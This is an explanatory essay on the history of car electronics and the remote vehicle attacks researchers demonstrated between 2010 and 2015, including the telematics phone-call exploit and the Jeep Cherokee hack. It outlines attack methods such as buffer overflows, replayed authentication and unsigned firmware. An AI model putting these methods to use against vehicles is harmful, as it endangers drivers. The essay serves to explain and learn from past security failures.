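# Why car safety engineers of the 1990s and 2000s did not easily foresee attacks over networks

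## The computers and networks inside a car, 1980 to 2010

Between about 1980 and 2010, carmakers turned the car from a mainly mechanical machine into a network of several dozen small computers, and in many models they connected that network to a cellular phone link. In 2010 and 2011, researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego, showed that an attacker could use those computers to take over the brakes and engine of a mass-produced car, eventually doing so by calling the car's built-in phone. Why did an industry with strong safety engineering build cars that a stranger could control through their phone link?

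Car safety engineering was strong. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, estimated in 2015 that safety technologies in vehicles had saved 613,501 American lives between 1960 and 2012. The estimate comes from a model of how many people would have died without the equipment, so it reflects engineering more directly than raw death counts, which also depend on roads and drivers. The raw counts were encouraging too. Claims Journal (2010) reported 33,808 US road deaths for 2009, the fewest since 1950, and a rate of 1.13 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, the lowest on record at that time. Electronics contributed to this. In *Securing Embedded Systems*, his dissertation on the car experiments, Koscher (2014) observed that carmakers had introduced much of the new software specifically to make cars safer, citing anti-lock brakes, but he was less sure that their designs had allowed for an attacker.

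### The parts of a family car of about 2009

A hypothetical mid-priced family car from 2009 has about 40 electronic control units (ECUs). Each ECU is a small computer that reads sensors and drives one function of the car, such as the engine or the door locks. The engine ECU, for example, measures the oxygen in the exhaust and uses the reading to adjust the mixture of fuel and air.

*The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* (2012), a National Academies report, explains that the accelerator pedal is usually connected to the engine electronically rather than by a cable. Sensors at the pedal send a signal to a controller, which commands an electric motor to open or close the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. More sensors on the throttle confirm its position. Hydraulic lines still carry pressure from the brake pedal to the wheels, but an anti-lock ECU monitors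 the speed of each wheel and lowers the pressure at any wheel that is about to lock. *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2011), by Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, named the parking brake and the steering as the last parts not under computer control. Even so, some cars could already steer themselves into a parking space.

Each ECU holds its own program, the firmware, and a mechanic can replace that program by reflashing the unit. The units vary enormously. Koscher described simple 8-bit chips with a few kilobytes of memory in the same cars as 32-bit machines with full operating systems. Both kinds are general-purpose computers in the sense that their behaviour depends on whatever program they run and not on their physical construction. (Koscher himself keeps the term for PCs and calls embedded computers special-purpose, though he adds that the distinction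 is blurring.)

ECUs need one another's data. For example, the gearbox ECU needs the engine speed to time a gear change. In early cars, engineers ran a separate wire for each connection, which became heavy and expensive as the number of units grew. It was also awkward, because a car with anti-lock brakes needed different wiring from the same car without them. A bus replaces those wires with one shared line, on which any ECU can send a message and the others can receive it. The most common type is the CAN bus (Controller Area Network), a standard for both the wiring and the format of the messages. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2010) described an everyday case of units working together, in which the driver presses a button on the key fob and a module in the trunk activates separate computers that unlock the four doors.

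Our family car has more than one bus. The Volvo XC90, the example used in *Automotive Communications* (Nolte, Hansson and Lo Bello, 2005), had the same layout. It had around 40 ECUs. One CAN bus, running at 500 kilobits per second, served the engine, gearbox and chassis, and a slower one at 125 kilobits per second served the doors, seats, climate control and other body electronics. The two were connected by a gateway, which Volvo called the Central Electronic Module. A gateway is an ECU on two or more buses that passes selected messages between them. It can also block messages. In the arrangement that the National Academies committee described, the engine's bus can share information with the rest of the car, but the gateway blocks control signals coming the other way.

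The XC90 had another network for its infotainment system, the dashboard equipment that handles radio, media, navigation and phones. In the imaginary car, this system plays CDs and connects to the driver's phone over Bluetooth (a short-range radio standard). It also turns up the radio as the car goes faster, so it needs the speed from elsewhere in the vehicle. In an expensive car, the software could be very large. According to Robert Charette's *This Car Runs on Code* (IEEE Spectrum, February 2009), Daimler's director of information technology reportedly said that the radio and navigation system of the Mercedes S-class alone had more than 20 million lines of code.

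The OBD-II port, under the dashboard, is the standard diagnostic socket through which mechanics read and reprogram the ECUs. Regulators wanted it for checking emissions equipment, but it typically gives direct access to the car's main CAN buses. By 2011, according to Checkoway and colleagues, most manufacturers had moved from dedicated handheld tools to ordinary Windows laptops, which mechanics connected to the port through an adapter.

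The last part is the telematics unit, the ECU that links the car to outside services over a cellular network. When the crash sensors register a collision, the unit places an emergency call, transmits the car's position and opens a voice line to an operator. The operator can also use the link for other tasks, such as unlocking the doors for an owner without a key.

### When the parts arrived

The equipment of that car accumulated over about thirty years.

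- 1970 and 1977: The US Congress passed the Clean Air Act, which demanded a 90 percent cut in emissions from new cars by 1975, and then amended it with a schedule of further reductions. Both dates are in the EPA's *Timeline of Major Accomplishments in Transportation, Air Pollution, and Climate Change*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency.
- 1977: General Motors sold the Oldsmobile Toronado with a microprocessor that timed the ignition spark. Evernham and Guetersloh (1978), in *MISAR*, their paper on the system, called it the first production car with a digital microprocessor.
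- 1981: On-board computers and oxygen sensors appeared in most new US cars. General Motors had by then put microprocessor engine controls, with about 50,000 lines of code, into its entire domestic passenger-car production.
- 1983 to 1987: Uwe Kiencke, an engineer at the German supplier Bosch, began developing CAN in 1983. He and two colleagues presented it in Detroit in February 1986, and Intel delivered the first CAN chip in mid-1987, according to CAN in Automation's *History of CAN technology*, written by the standard's association of users and manufacturers.
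- 1988: California began to require that cars monitor some of their own emissions equipment, a rule that engineers later called OBD I.
- 1991 to 1993: Mercedes-Benz put CAN into its upper-class cars from 1991, at first to connect the engine-management units. The international standard followed in November 1993.
- 1996: OBD II became compulsory for new petrol cars, in California and federally, from the 1996 model year, as the California Air Resources Board's *On-Board Diagnostic II (OBD II) Systems Fact Sheet* explains. In the same year General Motors launched its telematics service OnStar.
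- Late 1990s: Carmakers introduced the electronic throttle.
- 2009: A typical luxury sedan had 50 to 70 ECUs, on the estimate that Koscher used.

Emissions law explains the spread of engine computers better than it explains the first one, in the Toronado. Evernham and Guetersloh gave the aims of that system as better fuel economy and engine performance as well as cleaner exhaust. But computers reached most new cars in 1981, the first year in which new cars met the amended federal standards, and the National Academies committee gave federal emissions rules as the reason for the early engine units. Koscher also cites California's own legislation and the price of petrol.

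Accounts differ on the motive for CAN. Nolte and colleagues and the National Academies committee attribute the move to buses to the cost and weight of wiring. CAN in Automation says that Bosch mainly wanted to make new functions possible, and that the reduction in wiring was a by-product. These accounts can both be true, because Bosch may have designed the bus for different reasons than carmakers had for buying it.

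OnStar says it debuted in 1996 as a device that dealers installed in several 1997-model Cadillacs. CBS News' *OnStar Commemorates 15 Years* places the launch at that year's Chicago Auto Show.

The ECU count is the least certain number in the list. Charette's article gives 70 to 100 for premium cars and 30 to 50 for cheap ones, but Checkoway and colleagues cite him for "up to 70". Nolte and colleagues already wrote of up to 70 in 2005, and knew of models with close to 100. So 50 to 70 is probably low for the most expensive cars, and 40 is reasonable for the family car. On any of these counts, cars had large networks by the time anyone attacked one in public.

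### Safety, security and threat models

Safety is protection against accidents and faults, while security is protection against deliberate manipulation. Engineers can do very well at safety and hardly address security, as the anti-lock brake shows. If the anti-lock system fails, it shuts off and the brakes work in the conventional way. The wheels may lock and the car may skid, but the driver still has brakes. If somebody instead sends the anti-lock ECU a false command in the correct format, the unit does what its program prescribes for such a command, and the fallback may never start because nothing has failed.

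The field's vocabulary was much more about faults than attacks. Nolte and colleagues described the standard chain of events in a safety-critical network, in which a fault causes an error (an unintended state of the system), and the error may cause a failure. They then marked which network properties each of a car's subsystems needed. Chassis systems, which include the anti-lock brakes, and airbags needed fault tolerance and messages that arrive at predictable times. They marked security as required only for telematics and diagnostics, and not for the chassis, airbags, engine or infotainment system.

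They reasoned that security matters where outsiders can reach the communication, which is fair if the networks are separate. In the XC90, however, the infotainment control module appears in both the body electronics and infotainment groups, and the gateway joins the body bus to the bus that carries the brake controller. A chain of units therefore ran from the phone module to the brakes. This doesn't prove that a harmful command could have travelled along it, but the "no" beside the chassis depended on every unit in between.

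By 2012 the National Academies committee was listing unintended coupling, where connected systems accidentally pass each other incorrect information, alongside unauthorized access or changes to the vehicle's controls. Either could make a car behave dangerously, and the committee wanted manufacturers to prevent both.

To design for security, an engineer needs a threat model, which is a stated set of assumptions about who might attack a system, with what access and what skill. Checkoway and colleagues divided theirs into technical and operational capabilities. They assumed that the attacker has a car of the same model to study and can either reverse-engineer it or buy the necessary information, but cannot guess a long encryption key by trying every possibility. Operational capabilities concern how the attacker gets a harmful input to somebody else's car. The input could arrive through an intermediary,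 such as a mechanic's infected laptop or a doctored CD, from a radio transmitter between 5 and 300 metres away, or over a link that works from more than a kilometre away.

A system's attack surface is the set of channels through which an outsider can get data into it. In a 2009 family car, these include the OBD-II port, the CD player, the socket for a music player, Bluetooth, the key fob's radio, the chip in the key that releases the engine immobiliser, the tyre-pressure sensors (compulsory in the US from the 2007 model year), digital broadcast radio and the cellular link. Checkoway and colleagues looked for software that reads input from outside, because a mistake in such software can let the sender take over the ECU. They left satellite positioning off their list of practical routes because custom hardware did most of the signal processing in every car they knew of.

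A carmaker who assumes that every attacker must first get into the car has little reason to protect the car's internal network beyond locking the doors. That assumption was reasonable for a car of 1986, but much less so for one with a cellular connection. In the 2010 experiments, the attacker already had a connection to the internal network, and critics replied that a person with that much access could simply cut the brake lines. Checkoway and colleagues, from the same research group, accepted this criticism as justifiable and looked for ways in from outside.

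Several causes may explain why carmakers did not plan for attacks over networks. Software took over the work of mechanical parts. The control network and the diagnostic port accepted messages from any sender. Carmakers added entertainment and phone links one feature at a time. Hazard analysis, the systematic search during design for ways a system could cause harm, covered faults but not deliberate attacks. The industry had many suppliers and tight cost limits, and hardly anyone was attacking cars. But some researchers published warnings before 2010, which bear on how foreseeable the attacks were.

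## The remote attacks shown between 2010 and 2015

### Control from inside the car

On 19 May 2010, Karl Koscher and ten colleagues presented *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* at a security conference in Oakland, California (*CNS Researchers Identify Potential Network Security Risks of Modern Automobiles*, an announcement from UCSD CNS, a research centre at UC San Diego). The team had tested two 2009 cars of the same model, which they did not name. Valasek and Miller, security researchers who later attacked several cars themselves, mention in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015) that it was believed to be a Chevrolet Malibu.

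Koscher's team tested ECUs on a bench and the whole car on jack stands and on a closed runway. By sending messages over the car's internal network, they could control the lights, stop the engine, change the speedometer display, and apply or release individual brakes regardless of what the driver did with the pedal. Releasing the brakes is more surprising than applying them, because the hydraulic lines from the pedal were intact. Presumably the ECU that can lower the pressure at a locking wheel will also lower it on command at a wheel that is turning normally.

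The car had a low-speed bus for less critical equipment and a high-speed bus for the engine and brakes. An attacker on the low-speed bus should have been unable to reach the brakes, but the telematics unit was connected to both buses. The researchers reprogrammed it from the low-speed side, and it then forwarded their messages to the high-speed side. Checkoway and colleagues later explained that ECUs joining two buses accept new firmware over the bus by design, so an attacker may not need a programming mistake to do this. In this car, an attacker who controlled any ECU on either bus, including the CD player, could take control of all the others.

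The researchers were surprised at how easy the attacks were. They had guessed that the carmaker separated the buses for security, but people in the industry later told them that the usual reasons were bandwidth and ease of integration. The separation they got past may never have had a security purpose.

### Four routes from outside

For their 2011 paper, ten of the eleven authors looked for ways onto the network from outside.

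The car was a moderately priced sedan with fewer than 30 ECUs, and its maker had built between 100,000 and 200,000 of that model in the year. The team used two equivalent cars so that their results wouldn't depend on a peculiarity of one. They copied the firmware out of the ECUs, in most cases over the CAN bus, and studied how each program handled data from outside. They then attacked the car through the CD player and the mechanics' diagnostic tool, which an attacker reaches through an intermediary, and through Bluetooth at short range and a cellular call at long range. All four routes gave complete control of the car's computer systems.

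The CD player came from a major supplier of entertainment systems and was connected to the CAN bus. Its firmware still contained an old update function. If someone inserted a disc containing a file with a certain name, the player displayed a cryptic message and, unless the driver pressed the right button, replaced its firmware with the contents of the disc. The carmaker normally updated the player in a different way, and Checkoway and colleagues suspect that it did not know the function was there. They also found that the code for reading music files did not check whether the data would fit in the memory set aside for it. They exploited this with a song that played perfectly on a PC but made the CD player send messages of the attacker's choice to other ECUs.

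The adapter between a mechanic's laptop and the car's OBD-II port was a small Linux computer with Wi-Fi, and it accepted commands from any machine on the same network without checking who had sent them. An attacker who got onto the workshop's Wi-Fi could therefore reprogram a car through the adapter, provided that no mechanic was using it at that moment. The researchers also infected the adapter itself, so that it placed hidden code in the telematics unit of every car that a mechanic connected to it. One version of their program copied itself from adapter to adapter.

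Most of the telematics unit's Bluetooth software was a popular ready-made package, but the custom code connecting it to the rest of the unit copied incoming data in more than 20 places without clearly checking that it would fit. The researchers investigated only the first of these places and found a flaw that let any paired phone take over the unit. An attacker could therefore take over the unit by infecting the owner's phone, and the team wrote an innocent-looking Android app that attacked the car as soon as the phone connected.

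The attacker could also pair their own device. Normally the driver starts the pairing and reads a PIN off the dashboard, but the car also responded to pairing requests that nobody inside had started, and it allowed unlimited guesses at the PIN, eight or nine a minute. In three trials, the guessing took 13.5 hours, 12.5 hours and 15 minutes, with the car running throughout. Attacking one particular car this way is slow, but an attacker can try many cars at once. The team calculated that with a thousand cars leaving a parking garage, the first correct guess should come within a minute.

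Checkoway and colleagues rated each attack by how many cars it could affect and how much effort was needed to develop it. The ratings are their own rough judgements, made when they already knew the car very well.

| Attack | Access | Would the driver or mechanic notice? | Scale | Effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CD with a firmware update | Indirect physical | Yes, a cryptic message | Small | Medium |
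| CD with a doctored song | Indirect physical | Yes, the CD seems faulty | Medium | Medium to high |
| Commands to the mechanics' adapter | Indirect physical | No | Small | Low |
| Infection of the adapter | Indirect physical | No | Spreads by itself | Low |
| Bluetooth, through the owner's phone | Short-range wireless | No | Large | Low to medium |
| Bluetooth, with the attacker's device | Short-range wireless | No | Small | Low to medium |
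| Cellular call | Long-range wireless | No | Large | Medium to high |

The attacks through the adapter needed the least effort and did not enter through the car's own wireless links. Building the car without a cellular connection would not have prevented them, because the workshop's laptops were typically on the internet.

### A phone call to the car

The telematics unit had a mobile data connection, but it used ordinary voice calls for critical functions such as reporting a crash, because voice coverage extended further. Voice calls carry sound, so a software modem from Airbiquity converted the data to tones and back. Virtually all the popular telematics services in North America used this modem. In normal use, the calls connected the unit to the carmaker's call centre.

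The unit's software rested on several assumptions about that other party, and the attack broke them in turn.

1. Only the call centre can communicate with the car. In fact the unit answered other callers too, and on a pure data call it gave the driver no sign that a call was in progress. The researchers recorded the tones, worked out the format and wrote a compatible modem for a laptop. This was among the hardest parts of the project, since it required signal-processing skills that people who take software apart don't usually have.
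2. Messages are short. The modem could deliver 1,024 bytes at a time, but the code that received its messages expected no more than about 100, presumably because genuine commands were always shorter. A longer message overwrote other parts of the memory, and an attacker could use this to make the unit run a program of their own.
3. A stranger's message will fail the identity check. The unit did check the identity of callers, but a separate program did so at a later stage of processing. The oversized message took effect before it got that far.
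4. A caller who can't pass the check will run out of time. This assumption nearly saved the car. The attack needed more than 300 bytes, and at about 21 bytes a second they took about 14 seconds to send. The unit ended the call after 12 seconds if the caller had not passed the check.
5. Nobody can pass the check without the secret key. The unit sent each caller a random number, the challenge, and expected a reply calculated from that number and the key. But the random number generator started from the same value every time the unit switched on, so an eavesdropper could record a correct reply and use it again later. There was also a mistake in the code that examined the replies. For about one challenge in 256, it accepted certain wrong replies as correct, and an attacker could keep calling until one of those challenges came up.
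6. Whoever passes the check is the call centre. After getting through, the researchers' laptop extended the time limit to 60 seconds, called again and sent the long message. The unit then downloaded the rest of their software over its own internet connection. Since it was on every CAN bus in the car, it could send messages to the brakes and engine.

Checkoway and colleagues put the average number of calls at 128. That is right if no challenge repeats until all the possibilities have come up. If each call instead had an independent one-in-256 chance of success, the average would be 256. A laptop that dials automatically can manage either number. Repeated calling worked best with the car switched on, because otherwise the unit could shut down between calls and restart with the same challenge.

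These mistakes cause no trouble while the call centre is the only caller, because it has the key, sends short messages and doesn't reply incorrectly on purpose. Tests of whether the emergency call works would therefore probably not reveal them.

The team also carried out the final stage without a laptop. They stored the attack tones as an audio file on an iPod, dialled the car from an office phone and played the file into the mouthpiece. This worked because the attack did not need the car's replies. To prevent strangers from sending data to the car by calling it, the team suggested, among other fixes, using incoming calls only to wake it. The car would then make its own call for instructions.

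Once the researchers had taken control of a car, they could keep controlling it over the internet. They had two compromised cars, more than 1,000 miles apart, join the same chat channel, and both responded simultaneously to a single command. For safety, the command only made the audio systems chime. In other tests they recorded conversations in the cabin and had the car post its position online. They also staged a theft, in which the telematics unit unlocked the doors, started the engine and released the gear shift so that an accomplice without a key could drive the car. The accomplice drove only forwards and backwards because the team did not want to break the steering lock.

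The study covered one car model, and the researchers did not test how well the attacks would transfer to others. The attacks also took unusual skill to develop. The team wrote their own debugging software for the CD player and ruined many players in the process. They knew of no such attack outside research, and they regarded scenarios in which terrorists disable the brakes of many cars at once as highly speculative. But they had shown that an attacker could call a car of this model and take control of it.

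### A Ford, a Toyota and a survey of 21 vehicles

The university researchers did not publish the full details of their attacks, which made it hard for others to continue the work. Charlie Miller, a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek, of the security company IOActive, used a grant from DARPA, the US military's research agency, to study a 2010 Ford Escape and a 2010 Toyota Prius. They released their tools and data with IOActive's *Adventures in Automotive Networks and Control Units* (2013) so that others could build on their research.

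They connected a laptop to each car by cable, as Scientific American's *Fact or Fiction?* describes. They did not try to get in wirelessly, since the 2011 paper had already shown that this was possible in at least one car, and they concentrated on what an attacker could do once inside. Dark Reading's *Car Hackers Release Tools*, a report from the DEF CON hacker convention, lists steering, braking, acceleration and the engine among the features they controlled.

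A car that parks itself needs a steering ECU that accepts commands over the CAN bus, which was new. The Prius also had a collision-prevention system that could apply the brakes. When Valasek and Miller sent false braking commands, the real system kept reporting that no braking was needed, and the brake ECU acted on whichever message it received more often. They could therefore stop the car through a safety feature that was working roughly as its designers intended.

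Toyota replied that it and the rest of the industry concentrated on preventing attacks from wireless devices outside the car, and added, "We believe our systems are robust and secure." It was fair to point out that the Prius experiment needed a cable, but because the experiment did not test Toyota's wireless security, it was hardly evidence that wireless attacks would fail. Researchers had taken over another company's car by telephone two years earlier.

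Valasek and Miller counted only three models that researchers had examined in fine detail by 2014: the presumed Malibu, the Escape and the Prius. For a broader view, they compared 21 vehicles from model years 2006 to 2015 in *A Survey of Remote Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2014). They worked largely from the manufacturers' technical information sites and did not try to break into the cars.

"A Survey of Remote Automotive Attack Surfaces" (2014) divides an attack on a car's physical controls into three stages. The attacker first takes over an electronic control unit (ECU) that receives signals from outside the car. That ECU usually can't operate the brakes or steering, so the attacker must next get messages to one that can, which may mean tricking a gateway into forwarding them or taking the gateway over. Finally, the attacker has to find messages that make the target ECU do something dangerous,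 and these differ between manufacturers and sometimes between models.

Valasek and Miller assessed each stage using information they could look up: a vehicle's wireless inputs, the connections between those inputs and the ECUs with physical control, and the features that let a computer steer or brake. This measured the opportunity for attack, and they cautioned that a vehicle with many inputs might have excellent software while one with few might be trivial to attack. Still, the survey gave them a way to choose their next car to study. The 2014 Jeep Cherokee and two other vehicles combined many inputs with a simple network and many computer-controlled features.

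### The Jeep Cherokee

The Jeep's radio, a Uconnect touch-screen unit supplied by Harman, was connected to both of the car's CAN buses. One carried messages for the engine, brakes and steering, and the other for equipment such as the doors, heated seats and air conditioning.

Uconnect reached the internet through the mobile carrier Sprint, and any Sprint device in the country could contact any other. Valasek and Miller had expected Sprint to block this traffic and had bought miniature cell towers to get around the restriction. Valasek, in Pittsburgh, got a response from the Jeep in St. Louis.

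The radio's internal programs exchanged commands through a shared service. Such a service normally doesn't need to guard against the other programs, but this one also accepted connections from the cellular network without requiring any identification. One of its functions was to run any command it received, so the researchers didn't need a subtle programming mistake like those in the 2011 car. FCA US (2015), the American arm of Fiat Chrysler, told NHTSA that the communications port had been open unintentionally and that the radio's firewall rules were "widely open by default".

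After taking over the radio's main processor, the researchers could control the music and air conditioning and read the car's location. They could not yet control the brakes, because only a second chip in the radio could send messages on the CAN buses, and the main processor could make it send only a set of mostly fixed messages. Getting past this restriction took several weeks and was the most laborious part of the project. The second chip accepted new firmware from the main processor without checking for a cryptographic signature, which would have shown whether the firmware was genuine. The researchers installed a modified version that passed on any message they wanted.

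Even then, their control of the car had limits. Most ECUs ignored diagnostic messages when the car was moving faster than about 5 to 10 miles per hour, and Valasek and Miller needed such messages to disable the brakes or take full control of the steering. The Jeep also handled contradictory commands better than the Prius. When the Jeep's brake ECU received both real and false messages about an imminent collision, it switched off collision prevention. The researchers could get around this kind of check by first silencing the ECU that sent the real messages, but they did that with a diagnostic message, so the same speed restriction applied. CERT/CC, a centre that publishes advisories on software flaws, wrote that the vehicles' safety systems mitigated such attacks but did not completely prevent them.

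In July 2015, *Wired* published an account of driving the Jeep while the researchers attacked it. According to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, the researchers cut the transmission and later shut down the brakes, and the car ended up in a ditch beside the highway. They had not modified the Jeep beforehand. *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, a public notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, adds that they had bought it directly from a dealer and worked on the attack over several months.

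The same radio was in many other vehicles. Valasek and Miller scanned Sprint's network, without breaking into anything, and found 2,695 vehicles in one session, only 21 of them duplicates. They estimated the total at between 292,000 and 471,000 using a method biologists use to count animals, in which few repeat sightings imply that most of the population is still unseen. The recall covered three to five times as many, as the researchers acknowledged, but it included every affected vehicle built, and some of those may never have been online during the scans. They pointed out that one infected car could search for others and infect them without any action by the drivers. They did not build a program to do this and asked their readers not to.

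### The recall of 1.4 million vehicles

Fiat Chrysler knew about part of the problem well before the Wired article. Outside testers working for the company found the open port in January 2014, according to its chronology for NHTSA. Harman started on improvements immediately, and the first went into new 2015 models in July 2014. But Fiat Chrysler did not release an update for the 2013 and 2014 models already on the road until July 2015.

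Valasek and Miller reported the exposed service to Fiat Chrysler in October 2014, and in March 2015 they reported that they could reprogram the second chip. They did not tell the company until May 2015 that an attacker could reach the service over the cellular network as well as over Wi-Fi. So for most of this period, the company may have thought that an attacker would have to be within Wi-Fi range, about 30 metres from the car. That would help explain the slow response, but not why a car that went into production in 2013 had an unprotected service on its cellular link, when a 2011 paper had described a takeover by phone in detail.

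On 15 July 2015, Fiat Chrysler told NHTSA that it intended to issue a service bulletin and write to customers, and it released the software the next day. NHTSA received the researchers' report on 20 July, according to its *ODI Resume* (2015). The Wired article appeared on 21 July, and the same day NHTSA asked the company to treat the matter as a safety recall. The company agreed on 23 July. By then Sprint had blocked access to the port across its network, which prevented the known long-range attack without any work on the cars.

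Fiat Chrysler did not accept that the flaw was legally a defect. FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), an amended filing, describes the recall as a step to protect customers and lists 1,416,903 potentially affected vehicles, slightly more than the original. But FCA's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, begins by stating that the company "has decided that a defect, which relates to motor vehicle safety, exists", probably because American recall letters use standard wording.

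The amended filing also describes the attack as requiring physical access to a vehicle, which is misleading. The researchers needed a Jeep to study while preparing the attack, but the attack itself worked from a distance on other people's unmodified cars.

The company mailed owners a USB drive so they could install the new software themselves. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that 1,397,612 of 1,416,832 vehicles, or nearly 99 percent, had been repaired by July 2017. NHTSA's inquiry led to a further recall of 7,810 Jeep Renegades. Krisher (2016) reported for the Associated Press that the regulator also asked whether Harman's units in other manufacturers' cars had the same flaws and saw no reason to suspect that they did.

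NHTSA also looked for real attacks. Its closing summary, which a car-complaints website reprinted as *Chrysler Defect Investigation RQ15004*, covers 30 reports of thefts or odd behaviour that owners said were, or might be, caused by hacking. Twenty-six arrived after the Wired article. Most concerned the radio, navigation or air conditioning, three concerned stalled engines, and one concerned sudden acceleration. None involved the steering and braking effects that the researchers had demonstrated, and NHTSA confirmed no cases of hacking.

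## What changed when software replaced mechanical parts

None of these attacks would have worked on a car from 1970, because nothing in its engine or brakes ran a program. The shape and material of a mechanical part determine what it can do and how it can fail, whereas a software-controlled part does whatever it is programmed to do, within the limits of its motors and valves. The throttle is a useful example because carmakers have built it both ways and the US regulator spent years trying to cover both designs with one rule.

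### A cable and a program

In the older design, the accelerator pedal pulls a steel cable that opens the throttle, and a spring closes the throttle when the driver's foot comes off the pedal. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2012) explains that under Standard No. 124, the US rule on accelerator controls, the throttle must return to idle when the driver releases the pedal, and also when any one component comes apart at a single point. In an ordinary car, it must do so within one second. According to *Motor vehicle safety standards*, another notice about the rule, the original requirements were easy to apply because all cars then had mechanical controls.

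If a cable breaks or comes off, the spring closes the throttle and the car slows down. The cable can also stick, or the pedal can get caught, which leaves the throttle open. NHTSA blamed trapped pedals on loose floor mats, bunched carpets and, in at least one case, a sharp edge on a plastic pedal that snagged on the carpet. These failures can kill people, but there are few of them and a mechanic can usually see what happened. A cable can't open the throttle unless something pulls it, and it can't work properly in the workshop and then behave differently at 70 miles per hour.

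In an electronic throttle, an ECU and a motor replace the cable. The same motor can also hold the idle speed steady and move the throttle for cruise control, which had its own actuator in older cars. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* includes separate diagrams of possible causes of unwanted acceleration for the throttle, the pedal, cruise control and idle speed.

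| What goes wrong | Throttle cable | Electronic throttle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A connection breaks | The spring closes the throttle | The ECU loses a signal and cuts or limits engine power |
| A floor mat traps the pedal | The throttle stays open | The throttle stays open, unless the program gives the brake priority |
| The throttle jams | It stays where it jammed | It stays where it jammed, but the ECU can detect this and cut the fuel |
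| A sensor gives a wrong reading | Not applicable | The ECU can compare it with another sensor, but not if both are wrong in the same way |
| The program contains a mistake | Not applicable | The throttle moves wrongly, perhaps only in rare conditions |
| Somebody replaces the program | Not applicable | The throttle moves however the new program prescribes |

An electronic throttle can be safer than a mechanical one when a connection breaks, a pedal is trapped or a part jams. In August 2009, four people died near San Diego in a Lexus whose accelerator had apparently caught under a floor mat. The car had no brake override, which reduces engine power when the driver presses both pedals. Carmakers could add an override to an electronic throttle fairly easily, but a mechanical throttle would first have had to be replaced with an electronic one. By model year 2018, every new light vehicle on the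 US market had an override, according to a 2019 NHTSA notice. NASA had praised the override as a broad defence against mechanical, electronic and software failures.

The override protects much less against somebody who replaces the program, because it is usually part of the program. The new version can leave out both the override and the checks on the sensors. It can hold the throttle open after the driver releases the pedal, or work normally for months and then close the throttle while the car is overtaking. The code that Checkoway and colleagues placed in telematics units through the workshop adapter had a similar delay, waiting for a trigger such as a particular date and time.

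The hardware still sets some limits. The motor can't open the throttle past its stop, and no throttle program can turn the steering wheel. But within those limits, a reprogrammed throttle can fail by making any movement the motor can make, in any order and at any time.

NHTSA never found a good way to test for this. It has said that Standard No. 124 applies to electronic as well as mechanical controls, but the standard covers only disconnections. NHTSA proposed an update in 2002 and withdrew it in 2004, then proposed another in 2012 and withdrew it in 2019. The 2012 version excluded disconnections inside an electronic module. Even "idle" had become hard to define. General Motors commented that its engine software constantly varies the throttle and fuel to keep the engine steady, and Nissan wanted a tolerance of 50 percent. NHTSA replied that a much larger tolerance might allow an uncontrollable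 amount of power.

In 2019 the agency conceded that it did not know whether disconnections were an appreciable risk in electronic throttles. It also concluded that it could no longer treat the throttle separately from the car's other software. Accidental faults were the main difficulty throughout. Testing how the throttle responds to a hostile program would have been even harder, because the program could run the throttle normally during the test.

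### Why testing proves less about software

Engineers can test a throttle cable quickly. If it works at a quarter, half and full pedal, they can assume it works in between. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for military aircraft, explained why this is reasonable when he resigned from a panel advising the US missile defence programme. He wrote in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) that a system that follows continuous functions contains "no hidden surprises". A small change in the input always produces a small change in the output, provided the components stay within their normal range.

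A small change in input can make a digital system's behaviour jump, but digital systems built before computers had so few states that engineers could try every one. A state is one complete combination of the values a system holds at a given moment. Computer chips have many states, but they consist largely of copies of small circuits that a manufacturer can test exhaustively. Software has too many states to try, and it isn't made of repeated parts like these. A program that opens the throttle correctly when the pedal is at 49 and 51 percent could in principle do anything at 50.

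Nancy Leveson, a system safety specialist at MIT, made a similar argument to the car industry in about 2000, in *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems*. She gave the example of TCAS II, the system that warns airline pilots of a possible collision. Her group's model of its logic has about 10^40 states, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need roughly 3 × 10^23 years to check them all. Engineers can be reasonably confident that a program will work in ordinary use without checking every state, because they can concentrate on the situations that drivers commonly meet. But this is poor preparation for an attacker, who can look for the inputs that nobody tried.

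Leveson also described a "curse of flexibility". A mechanical linkage takes up space and costs money, so designers think carefully before they make one part of a machine depend on another. Software lets them add a dependency with a few lines of code, and there is no obvious point at which the design becomes too complicated to understand.

Her account of software accidents makes it harder to argue that good safety engineering would have prevented the attacks. She wrote that almost all such accidents came from wrong or incomplete requirements rather than from programs that failed to meet their requirements. In one case, an F-16 test pilot commanded the landing gear to retract while the aircraft was on the runway, and the computer retracted it because nobody had required it to check for weight on the wheels. This resembles an attack in which an ECU carries out a correctly formatted command at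 a dangerous moment. An engineer who took the lesson seriously might have added a check that also hindered attackers.

But several of the 2011 attacks depended on ordinary coding mistakes, such as copying a message into memory without checking its length. Such mistakes may account for few recorded accidents, because an overlong message with harmful contents hardly ever arises by chance. The mistake can stay in a product harmlessly for years until somebody sends such a message on purpose. So engineers who rightly learned from past accidents would have had reason to give these mistakes low priority. Leveson's paper does not discuss deliberate attack.

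The Toyota investigation also shows that a program is much harder to examine than a pedal. In the Lexus, investigators found the floor mats in the driver's footwell. The government brought in NASA to find out whether electronics had caused other cases of unwanted acceleration. The U.S. Department of Transportation reported in 2011 that NASA had found no evidence of an electronic malfunction behind the large accelerations, but this did not prove that no such malfunction could occur. The department was also considering broad research into the "reliability and security" of electronic controls.

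### From fixed circuits to operating systems

Electronics brought these problems gradually. An engineer could build an electronic throttle from a simple circuit that compares the pedal's voltage with the throttle's and runs the throttle motor until they match. The circuit has no stored program, so its function depends on its wiring, much as a cable's function depends on its shape. An intruder could feed it a false voltage or resolder it, but only at the car.

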